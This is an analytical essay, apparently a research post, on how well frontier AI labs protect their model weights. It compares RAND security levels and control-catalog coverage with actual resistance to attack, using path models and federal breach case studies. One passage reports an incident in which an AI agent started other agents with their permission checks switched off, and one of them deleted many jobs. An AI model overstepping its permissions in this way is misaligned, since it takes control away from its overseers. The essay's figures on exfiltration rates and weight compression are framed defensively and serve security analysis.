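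The rating also leaves out some things a state might want to steal. Faisal reports that on 2 December, two days before the newspaper's report, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An adversary could use such a discovery without having the weights. RAND's original levels cover weights, and its later scale for algorithmic insights covers methods of building AI, not results in cryptography.

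### How much a rater can see from outside

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper's sources described the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This objection is also the reason to think RAND was the rater, since EconoTimes says only that RAND wrote the standards the reviewers used.

The objection is serious, because many of the measures that matter most at SL3 are hard to see from outside. Outsiders can get some idea of the size of a security team from job advertisements and staff profiles. It is much harder for them to find out how many people can copy the weights, whether researchers work through restricted interfaces, or whether the lab has two independent layers of defence. Labs also have a reason to hide their honeypots, which work poorly if outsiders can recognise them.

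The federal part of the SL3 benchmark raises the same problem. It calls for SP 800-171 or an equivalent. SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, including synchronised clocks and locks on idle sessions. RAND's assessors could not have confirmed that Anthropic met these without access or documents from the company. If they had neither, their result must be at least partly an estimate.

How far such an estimate might be off depends on the treatment of unknowns. Suppose an assessor can confirm 12 of the roughly 40 measures that SL3 adds, can establish that 2 are missing, and has no evidence about the other 26. The lab's coverage of those measures is then somewhere between

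12 ÷ 40 = 30 per cent and (12 + 26) ÷ 40 = 95 per cent.

An assessor who assumes that unseen security measures don't exist will underrate a lab that is discreet about them, while one who accepts the lab's public statements may overrate it. Lack of access can therefore hide strengths or weaknesses, including a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Anthropic's objection is a good reason to doubt the rating's precision, but not by itself a reason to think the true level is higher.

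Assessors who lack access to a lab's systems can still interview current and former staff, look for past security lapses, or test whatever the company exposes to the internet. Such evidence can be strong when it reveals a weakness, because a researcher who gets in has shown that at least one route was open. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI. Whether such a break-in is evidence about the security of the model weights depends on which systems the intruders reached.

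Some security improvements are easy to overrate because they are visible from outside. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that labs were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4 both include having security staff who have dealt with state-level attackers, and an outsider could see a lab satisfy that item by hiring. But the new staff still need time, money and authority before their experience affects how the lab stores its weights.

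### What Anthropic reports about itself

A lab's own security staff have access that outside raters lack, but they also have reasons to make the company look good, so their admissions of weakness deserve more trust than their claims of strength. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in the August report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer meets the standard it has in mind, and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

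Anthropic protects its weights under what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a company standard whose number has no formal connection with RAND's. According to ai.rud.is, the standard is meant for cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use novel zero-day chains, which combine several zero-days to get through successive defences. Set beside RAND's categories, the scope looks like this:

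| Attacker | RAND category | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hacking groups | Up to OC3 | In scope |
| Industrial spies | OC3 | In scope |
| Disgruntled employee with access to sensitive resources | OC3 | Depends on what counts as "sophisticated" |
| State group using known flaws or stolen passwords | Up to OC4 | Not explicitly excluded |
| State group using a novel zero-day chain | OC4 or OC5 | Out of scope |

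The third row could determine whether Anthropic is at SL3. RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates, so a lab at SL3 has to be likely to stop both. If a capable engineer with a grievance counts as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's security isn't designed to reach SL3, however good it is against outsiders. If the term covers only trained spies or people with unusual privileges, ASL-3 might be close to SL3. On either reading, the company's own description is compatible with "at or just below SL3".

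The agreement between RAND's rating and Anthropic's risk report is weaker evidence than it looks. If RAND rated Anthropic without seeing its systems, it may well have used the company's published statements, including the risk report, and the two would then rest partly on the same evidence.

The fourth row shows that the company hasn't excluded every state attacker, since states also use ordinary methods when those are enough. But a lab can't choose which methods a state will try, so a defence that holds only if the attacker doesn't use its best tools gives limited assurance to the owner of a very valuable target.

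The attackers a company lists as "in scope" are those its defence is designed for, while RAND's levels describe the attackers a defence would probably stop. A company could put criminal groups in scope, build a sensible defence against them, and still lose its weights to one because somebody configured a server badly. The exclusions are more informative, because a company seldom stops an attacker it hasn't planned for.

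### Ten controls, six of them with hidden caveats

The appendix also lists ten controls that protect the weights:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to weights
- allowlisting of binaries, so that only approved programs run
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be located
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities
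- network segmentation
- central monitoring that looks for anomalies
- network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations.

Several of the ten controls in the company's appendix resemble controls in the federal catalog. Two-person approval is similar to AC-3(2), and bandwidth limits are one way of meeting SC-7(10), neither of which is in NIST's baselines. A lab could therefore implement the whole high baseline without these two controls, which are among the most relevant to weight theft. The ten controls shouldn't be read as a share of the baseline's 370 items, because the appendix describes selected protections for one asset and the company doesn't present it as a complete inventory.

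The list specifies only one parameter, one hour between re-authentications. It gives no figure for the bandwidth limits, and depending on that figure, copying out the full weights could take less than a day or decades.

Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, and redacted them. The public version doesn't show which six. Under a strict scoring rule, where any unsatisfied part fails the whole control, a reader could count anywhere from four to ten of them as implemented. The two that bear most directly on copying the weights are probably the bandwidth limits and two-person approval. If the caveats had fallen at random, the chance that both of these escaped would be

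4/10 × 3/9 ≈ 13 per cent.

Caveats aren't randomly distributed, and some may be trivial, such as an exception for emergency repairs, but the calculation still gives some idea of how much less informative the redactions make the list. The company has good reason to redact, because a precise account of where a control fails would help a thief. Any lab that publishes a description of its security will face the same conflict, which gets worse as the description becomes more useful to an assessor.

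The risk report also describes an incident that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor monitored it automatically. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

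This was neither a theft nor an intrusion, and monitoring AI agents may be separate from monitoring access to weights. But it matters for the ratings because Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes if an assessor had asked only whether it monitors its agents.

Self-assessment can also leave out an entire system. Between May 2025 and April 2026, traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The error concerned misuse rather than weight theft, but it resembles the boundary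 problem in a contractor's score, where overlooked machines can't lower the result. Anthropic found and published the error itself, which few outside raters could have done.

### What the lab recommends and what it has promised

Anthropic uses RAND's scale in its recommendations for the industry. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, recommends that developers protect their weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. The current version keeps a similar aim, which thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Risk Report*: the theft of weights should add no significant risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

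Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 to the industry, which goes well beyond the company's own protection. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, and an insider with the chief executive's access would be among the hardest to stop. A reader who finds "SL4" in the policy could easily mistake it for a description of the company's own security.

Anthropic's plans for improvement are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for the coming months and years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes one goal as launching "moonshot" research projects towards unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic says that missing its goals would reflect poorly on it, but also that they are "no hard commitments". By 2 April 2026 it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It is easy to verify that a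 project has launched, but the project does not protect against theft until the research produces a defence and the lab installs it.

A lab may also have to improve its defences just to keep its present rating. Anthropic's August report, as described by ai.rud.is, gives several reasons why protecting weights will get harder. The company is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. And as labs make it harder to misuse a model through their own services or to train a copy on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A lab could therefore become more vulnerable to theft even if it kept all its current controls, so a rating needs to include the date of its evidence as well as its publication date. The press accounts of the December ratings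 give only the publication date.

Rosen's proposals would move the labs towards the upper levels. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen supply chain controls, and restrict what employees can access. These changes could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which might make up for some of the limits of private vetting that the SL5 draft acknowledges.

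Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, sees a mismatch between what labs say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. Mehta reports that Neuberger told the newspaper the labs could do much more and should be required to. She didn't assign the companies a level.

### No rating based on the full catalog

None of these public ratings is based on a full assessment against SP 800-53, and none includes a score under SP 800-171, although a lab would need to meet the SP 800-171 requirements or their equivalent to reach RAND's SL3 benchmark. A FedRAMP authorisation does use SP 800-53, but only for the cloud service it covers.

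The ratings are therefore a poor test of whether control coverage predicts resistance. A proper test would require a coverage figure and an independent measure of resistance for the same system at about the same time. The labs' coverage is unknown, and the rated level may be a guess based on whichever security measures the rater could see.

The ratings do suggest, more narrowly, that neither lab could stop the most capable state attackers. No rater places either lab at SL4, and Anthropic, the rater with the best access, concedes that the most capable attackers are beyond its present defences. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner, consisting of the newspaper's two sources, Rosen's judgement and general statements about the industry, including Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer meets the bar. Anthropic presumably can't inspect OpenAI's systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's.

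Better evidence would have to come from someone with access and some independence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how the company selects external reviewers for its risk reports, when they work and what access they get. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the authority to request such reviews. A reviewer who could read the six redacted caveats and test the ten controls could settle several questions that the December ratings leave open, even if the public saw only the conclusion.

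## Why control coverage and resistance to attack come apart

Resistance is the chance that a system withstands an attempt by an attacker of stated capacity. Simple arithmetic can show when resistance should agree with coverage, even without data on real labs. Coverage is a sum, so a lab can make up for a missing control by adding one elsewhere. But an attacker who wants the weights needs only one open route and can ignore the controls on the others.

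In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian uses a walled city to illustrate three ways security can depend on defenders' efforts. The city's safety could depend on the combined work of all the builders (total effort), on the height of the wall at its lowest point (weakest link), or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the highest one (best shot). Varian credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with analysing these three cases in 1983. A coverage score treats security as total effort, but security is closer to a weakest link because attackers can choose their route.

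In Varian's model, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because the weakest-link system depends on whoever finds it hardest to be careful. A lab that adds offices and computing providers could therefore have more controls and also be easier to steal from.

### A model of paths

A path is a series of steps that ends with the weights in the attacker's hands. If *p₁* is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later *p* is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

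chance for the path = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The attacker has to complete every step on a path but needs only one path. The overall chance of theft is therefore at least as high as the chance for the easiest path. If the paths are independent and the attacker tries each of them once,

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₘ),

where each *P* is the chance for one path. Resistance is 1 minus this figure.

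Two more hypothetical labs, C and D, face the same attacker. Lab C has 95 of 100 required controls, but one of the five missing controls leaves open a two-step attack path. The attacker has an 80 per cent chance of tricking an engineer into giving up a password, and then a 70 per cent chance of copying the weights from a research server that the engineer can use. Lab D has 75 of the controls, but its gaps leave only five independent attack paths, each with a 5 per cent chance of success.

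| | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 75% |
| Open paths | 1 | 5 |
| Chance for each path | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 5% |
| Chance of theft | 56% | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% |
| Resistance | 44% | 77% |

Lab C is more than twice as likely to have its weights stolen. If it added four of its five missing controls, its coverage would rise to 99 per cent, but it would still face a 56 per cent chance of theft if the fifth were the one on the attacker's path.

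Singhal and Ou similarly argue in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (NIST, 2011) that nobody can determine a network's security by counting its vulnerabilities, because attackers combine them. An attack graph maps those combinations, showing which steps an attacker can take from each position and what each step makes possible next.

The main example is a small company network with one flaw in the public web server, one in the employees' workstations and one in the database server. An attacker on the internet can't reach the database directly but can go through the workstations. This route succeeds if an employee visits a malicious website (probability 0.8), the attack on the browser works (0.9) and the attacker then breaks into the database (0.6). The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43 per cent. Including the route through the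 web server raises the total to 47 per cent.

| Change | Known flaws left | Chance that the database falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 47% |
| Fix the web server | 2 | 43% |
| Fix the workstations | 2 | 12% |
| Fix the database server | 2 | 0% |
| Block workstations from reaching the database | 3 | 12% |

Each of the three repairs removes one flaw, but their effects range from almost nothing to complete protection against the known attacks. The firewall change in the last row removes no flaws, yet it protects the database as much as fixing the workstations does. Singhal and Ou count flaws, but the same reasoning applies to controls, because the effect of either depends on its position on the graph.

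*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes attack graphs as a way to estimate an attacker's chance of success across all feasible paths. According to a survey, *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), software that generates these graphs needs three inputs: a set of known attack types, a detailed description of the system, and a profile of the attacker's abilities and tools. A coverage score doesn't take the attacker into account, so it's the same whether the attacker is a hobbyist or a state.

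The multiplication also has a weakness. Singhal and Ou find it intuitive that a longer path carries less risk. Another survey, *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), warns that this is often untrue. One reason is that an attacker who has managed three difficult steps is probably skilled enough for the fourth. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass any step 90 per cent of the time, and half are beginners who pass 10 per cent of the time. The average for a step is 50 per cent, which suggests that 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent, of attackers would complete a four-step path. The true figure is

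(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 33 per cent,

nearly all of it due to the experts. A lab that worries about states should therefore estimate each step for a state attacker and not for attackers in general.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, as in the earlier calculation for RAND's levels. Repeated attempts also shrink Lab D's advantage. If the attacker tries each of Lab D's five paths three times, the chance of theft rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent, almost as high as the chance of theft from Lab C on a single attempt.

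Whether attempts are independent depends on what the 5 per cent represents. If it is the chance that an employee falls for a trick on a given day, an attempt the next day has a new 5 per cent chance of working. But if it is the chance that a certain flaw exists, an attacker who has searched thoroughly without finding it gains nothing by searching again. Failed attempts can also alert the lab. Repeated attempts therefore help attackers most on routes that involve people and against labs that don't notice the failures.

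### A parameter can matter more than a control

Limits on outgoing data are a good example of how much a single value can matter. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made the case for them in 2024. Two labs might each have such a limit, one at a gigabit per second and the other at a megabit per second. To copy one terabyte, a thief would need

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours,

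at the first lab, and

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days,

at the second. Both labs have implemented one control, and a coverage score gives them the same credit for it.

The slower rate helps mainly because it gives the defenders time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day, so the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

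(1 − daily chance of detection) ^ (number of days).

If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of being caught each day, a theft that takes 93 days succeeds about 15 per cent of the time, while one that takes 2.2 hours almost always succeeds.

However, the limit has to be based on how much data the thief sends, not on the size of the original file. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to spend computing power on restoring the model could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100. In the example, sixteenfold compression cuts the 93 days to about six and raises the thief's chance of success from 15 to 89 per cent. RAND advised assuming that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file, so a lab that planned for exactly ten would probably set the limit too high. The factor of 16 comes from tests on a small open model. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models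 compress better, though they did not test a frontier lab's weights.

A well-chosen limit on outgoing data is unusually valuable because it applies to every route through the network, including routes nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 gigabytes, so a thief can't take more than that over the network by any method. In the path model, the limit makes the last step of every network path harder, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that the limit also can't be lower than the amount of data the lab has to send its customers, though compressing the text it sends would allow a stricter limit.

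When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it reported more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. It expected these limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, but it gave no figure for them then or in its later risk report. The bandwidth limit makes up less than 1 per cent of those controls in an unweighted count.

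### Controls that fail together

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest part. It argues that engineers build secure systems with spare capacity rather than as chains, just as they build planes that can keep flying after an engine fails. The path model partly supports this, because a thief has to get past every barrier on a path. If Lab C added a third barrier that stops nine attackers out of ten, its 56 per cent would fall to 5.6 per cent.

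But this holds only if the barriers fail separately. Suppose two barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that administrators manage both through the same login system, and that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking it over and switching both off. The chance that both fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent,

about six times as high. A third barrier run through the same login system lowers this only to 5.1 per cent, and no number of further barriers can bring it below 5. Each of them would still add a full point to an unweighted count.

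RAND's requirement for independent layers addresses this problem directly, as does the SL5 draft's rule that paired encryption devices come from different manufacturers. The catalog's enhancement SR-3(1), which Thiergart and colleagues include in the SL5 draft, also requires an organisation to use diverse suppliers for the components it chooses. But two products from different suppliers may still run on the same operating system, depend on the same administrators or send their alerts to the same overworked team.

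### Outside the boundary and between audits

A coverage score leaves out any attack path through machines that the assessor never examines. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) audited three American security standards line by line, covering card payments, federal tax data and the electricity grid, and found this problem in the card payment standard. That standard applies only to the part of the network that holds card data, so a company with no security controls anywhere else could pass. An intruder could then start in the unprotected part and work inwards. The researchers thought this would seldom happen but would be critically severe if it did. They also cite companies that redesigned their networks to reduce what auditors would examine.

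Stevens and colleagues assumed that an organisation followed each standard perfectly, and they still found 148 security concerns. They asked four experts who worked with the standards to review 49 of these. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The reviewers saw a deliberately serious selection of the concerns, and not all of them would carry over to SP 800-53, but several show how a lab could implement a control and gain little from it:

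- The tax standard requires an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that should be there, so staff could list an intruder's machine as legitimate.
- Ten requirements in the card standard set no deadline or interval for the action they call for.
- The tax standard makes staff change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down.

The password rule is the biggest problem for a coverage score, because following it raises the score but probably lowers security. A weighting scheme could account for this only by giving the rule a negative weight.

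Quality also changes over time. Some organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. New York City's cybersecurity command spent about four months preparing for one inspection under the tax standard. An assessment made right after such preparation may reflect the organisation at its best.

Coverage can also understate resistance to attack, because exceeding the standard doesn't raise the score. The New York experts rejected two of the findings because the city already did more than the standard required, for example by encrypting whole tax records.

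### Unknown flaws, recruited insiders and reused tools

The zero in the attack-graph table means the database server has no *known* flaw left. Singhal and Ou list zero-days, flaws not yet publicly known, among the problems their method hasn't solved. Such flaws are fairly common even in software that many security experts study. According to RAND, OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic, had 21 reported high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years, or about one every five months. Each existed before anyone reported it, and capable attackers often find such flaws years earlier. A lab can install every update on the day it appears, satisfy its patching controls and still be open to zero-days.

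An insider changes the calculation by starting partway along a path. Suppose an outsider has to get into the network (20 per cent), reach the research servers (30 per cent) and copy the weights past the remaining controls (50 per cent). The chance for this path is 3 per cent. An engineer who already works on those servers needs only the last step. If a foreign service has a 20 per cent chance of recruiting such a person, the path through the engineer succeeds

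0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent

of the time. Most of the lab's controls may protect the two steps that the engineer skips. Two-person approval is different because it applies to the last step, and it would force the service to recruit or deceive someone else as well.

Reusing tools also lowers a state's cost per attack. RAND distinguishes flaws in one target's own systems from flaws in widely used software. The second kind is harder to find but works against many targets. If a state uses a $500,000 browser attack against 50 organisations, the average cost is $10,000 per target. But each use risks exposing the tool, so a state may keep its best ones for important targets. This gives an ordinary company some protection but doesn't help a frontier lab much.

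This weakens deterrence, one of the ways controls normally help. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if its ratio of costs to potential gains is higher than the defender's. Controls that raise an attacker's costs may therefore send a criminal group elsewhere. A state that already owns the tools and values the weights very highly has less reason to give up.

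### The case for counting

Defenders of catalogs could fairly object that Labs C and D are contrived. Lab D has 25 missing controls and only five weak paths, while Lab C has the bad luck that one of its five gaps is a disaster. Suppose instead that every missing control opens one independent path with a 5 per cent chance of success:

| Missing controls | Coverage | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
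| 5 | 95% | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% |
| 25 | 75% | 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72% |

In this example, the lab with higher coverage is much safer. Coverage is a good guide to resistance when gaps are roughly equal in importance and scattered at random, but not when a few matter far more than the rest. Assuming equal, random gaps is more reasonable for attackers who scan for any common weakness than for a state that studies one lab for a year. Coverage may also indicate general competence, since a lab with 95 controls in place probably has more security staff and management support than one with 75.

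Missing basic controls also give attackers a way in. RAND cites automated scans that found known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40 per cent of websites. Attackers of every size can use such weaknesses, and a state has no reason to use a zero-day where an old flaw will work. A very low coverage score is therefore stronger evidence about a lab's security than a very high one, because a lab without multi-factor authentication, software updates or access limits almost certainly has an easy way in, and having all of them doesn't rule one out.

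Another defence is that SP 800-53 already contains much of what its critics ask for. It has controls for penetration testing, in which testers try to break in (CA-8), and for threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders that the usual defences have missed (RA-10). SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests. Tailoring lets a lab choose strict parameters and add controls against the attackers it expects. On this view, a lab that merely collects controls is misusing the catalog. Such misuse seems to be common, though. All four experts who worked with Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist.

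The strongest argument for a list of controls is that assessors can check it, whereas nobody can directly observe resistance to attack. Even years without a theft are only weak evidence of resistance. A lab with a 10 per cent chance of theft each year has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without one, and a lab with a 1 per cent chance has a 97 per cent chance. Three years without a theft are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the safer lab. A theft may also have gone unnoticed, since according to RAND most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them.

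Path models also depend on rough estimates. Singhal and Ou took their figures for software flaws from a public severity scale with only three grades of difficulty, which they converted to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The user of the tool has to supply the 0.8 for an employee visiting a malicious website, perhaps by surveying administrators. A regulator could write "implement these 370 controls" into a contract and later check whether the lab had done so. A requirement to "keep the chance of theft below 5 per cent" would be much harder to enforce, because the lab and the regulator could each build a reasonable model and get different answers.

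These replies deal with some of the gaps much better than others:

| Gap | What a lab can do with the catalog | What coverage still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Weak parameters | Set strict values through tailoring | The values |
| Controls that fail together | Use diverse suppliers; test several layers in one exercise | Shared logins, software and staff |
| Systems outside the boundary | Draw a wider boundary and let testers start outside it | Paths through machines still left out |
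| Poor operation | Test controls often and without warning | How well they work between tests |
| Unknown flaws | Hunt for intruders; cap outgoing data | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
| Recruited insiders | Screen staff and require two-person approval | Whether someone has already been recruited |
| Reused state tools | Make each step harder | The attacker's costs |

A lab that uses the catalog well can largely close the gaps from weak parameters and poor operation, and it can close the boundary gap if it is honest about where its weights are. It can narrow the gaps from shared failures and insiders. The gaps from unknown flaws and reused tools remain because they depend on what the attacker has.

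The coverage score may barely change even when a control from the catalog closes a gap. Suppose Lab C commissions a penetration test and the testers reach the weights by the two-step path. An assessor can still mark CA-8 as satisfied, because the control requires only that the lab conduct the test. If the lab then adds the missing control and cuts the second step's chance of success from 70 to 5 per cent, the chance of theft by that path falls from 56 to 4 per cent, while the lab's coverage score rises only from 95 to 96.

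## What intrusions and red-team tests show about compliant systems

Hypothetical labs can show that a lab's coverage of a control catalog may not match its resistance to attack, but not how often this happens. Real systems that were required to follow a federal catalog and then faced a capable attacker provide better evidence, and most of the best-documented ones did badly.

A breach shows a fault in the catalog only if the required controls were in place, worked as intended and still failed to stop the attacker. In other cases the organisation never put the controls in place or ran them badly, and an honest assessor would have given it a poor result before the breach. Official inquiries seldom separate these cases, so telling them apart takes some inference.

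### Personnel files at OPM

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds the US government's personnel files, including background investigations for security clearances. Federal law required it to apply SP 800-53. Intruders whom US officials linked to China took information on more than 21.5 million people, including employees' relatives and friends, according to EPIC's *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016).

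Attackers first gained access to OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned of the breach about 20 months later, in March 2014, when another part of the government alerted the agency. A second intruder entered while OPM was still preparing to expel the first, and stayed for about 11 months, until April 2015.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked some of the controls that federal rules required. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal decision that a system's controls are good enough for it to operate. None of the agency's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card, although federal policy required it.

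The main inquiry, the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), was written by the Republican majority's staff about an agency in a Democratic administration, which may have affected its tone. But the inspector general had made similar criticisms for years before anyone discovered the theft. The committee staff blamed "culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*.

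This case mostly supports the catalog. OPM's coverage of the controls was poor, as the auditors said, and so was its resistance to attack. FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016) quotes the committee staff as writing that, with basic controls and faster use of newer tools, OPM could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft". This is a weaker claim than saying that a compliant OPM would have kept a state attacker out.

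### Microsoft's cloud email

In 2023 a group linked to China read email that government agencies and others kept in Microsoft's Exchange Online. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

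Unlike OPM, Microsoft had the required paperwork. Its email service for agencies held a FedRAMP authorisation, so assessors had checked it against a baseline drawn from SP 800-53. The intrusion still went unnoticed for about a month until a customer detected it. The State Department saw suspicious activity on 15 June 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

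The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the government set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board blamed a cascade of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft in its main findings, which Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) reproduces.

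One of those errors involved a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. The key dated from 2016 and should no longer have been in use. Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic process for replacing them. The board found that other large cloud companies had controls in this area that Microsoft lacked.

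It is hard to say whether weak parameters or a narrow boundary made the assessment misleading, and both may have contributed. SP 800-53 covers cryptographic keys in SC-12, but under that control an organisation manages them according to requirements it defines for itself, so a provider could comply with a weak rule about replacement. The key also belonged to Microsoft's consumer accounts, which are not a federal system. It worked on government mailboxes only because of a separate flaw, so FedRAMP's assessors probably had little reason to look at it.

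The board evidently thought the standards were partly to blame. Besides criticising Microsoft, it recommended updating FedRAMP, adding special reviews of authorised services after very serious incidents, and having NIST take account of the threats that cloud providers had faced. This comes closer than the OPM breach to direct evidence against the way the government applies its catalog. But when the board reported, Microsoft had not established how the attackers got the key, so nobody can be sure which control would have stopped them.

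More encouragingly, the State Department caught a nation-state attacker that the provider had missed. The department had paid for more detailed logs than most customers received, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. Logging and monitoring are standard catalog controls, and the department ran them better than it had to.

### A simulated state attack on a federal agency

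In early 2023, CISA ran an exercise called SILENTSHIELD against an unnamed civilian federal agency. According to CISA's advisory, its red team imitated a state's hackers over a long period without notifying the agency's defenders. CISA then worked with the agency to fix the problems the team had found.

A CISA red team gained extensive access to a federal agency's systems and went unnoticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Early on, CISA told a few agency officials who knew about the test that a server lacked an available security update, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it.

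The official explanation mostly concerns how the agency operated its controls. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* lists poor separation between parts of the network and inadequate logs. ITPro adds weak perimeter firewalls and too much trust between systems. Even NIST's low baseline includes controls for boundary protection, log review, monitoring and repairing known flaws, so the rules required the agency to have something in place for each.

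The agency's monitoring had a different kind of weakness, because it relied heavily on recognising tools and behaviour already known to be malicious. An assessor could fairly mark such monitoring as present and working, since SI-4, the control for system monitoring, lets the organisation set its own monitoring objectives. It would catch many criminals who reuse familiar tools but miss a state that carefully avoids them.

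CISA's advisory does not give the agency's coverage or its authorisation record. With them, SILENTSHIELD would come close to a proper test of one yardstick against the other. The paperwork gave fair warning if assessors had already marked most of these controls "other than satisfied", but false assurance if they had passed them.

### Weapon systems under test

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed tests of major Pentagon weapon programmes from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the programmes that went through operational testing had vulnerabilities that could affect their missions. Testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and largely went undetected. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day.

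GAO attributed this partly to basic problems such as poor password management and unencrypted communications, and partly to the Defense Department's late start on security. Both suggest missing or badly operated controls. The systems were also not all under the same rules, because the department moved to a process based on SP 800-53 only in 2014, long after many of the weapons were designed.

The most relevant evidence in GAO's report is that some officials said their systems were secure but could not produce test results to show it, and instead listed the controls they had implemented. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a set of slides by a GAO assistant director, lists "pointing to controls" among the obstacles to progress, along with discounting test results and not understanding the threat. Programmes were also slow to act on test results. One had corrected only one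 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

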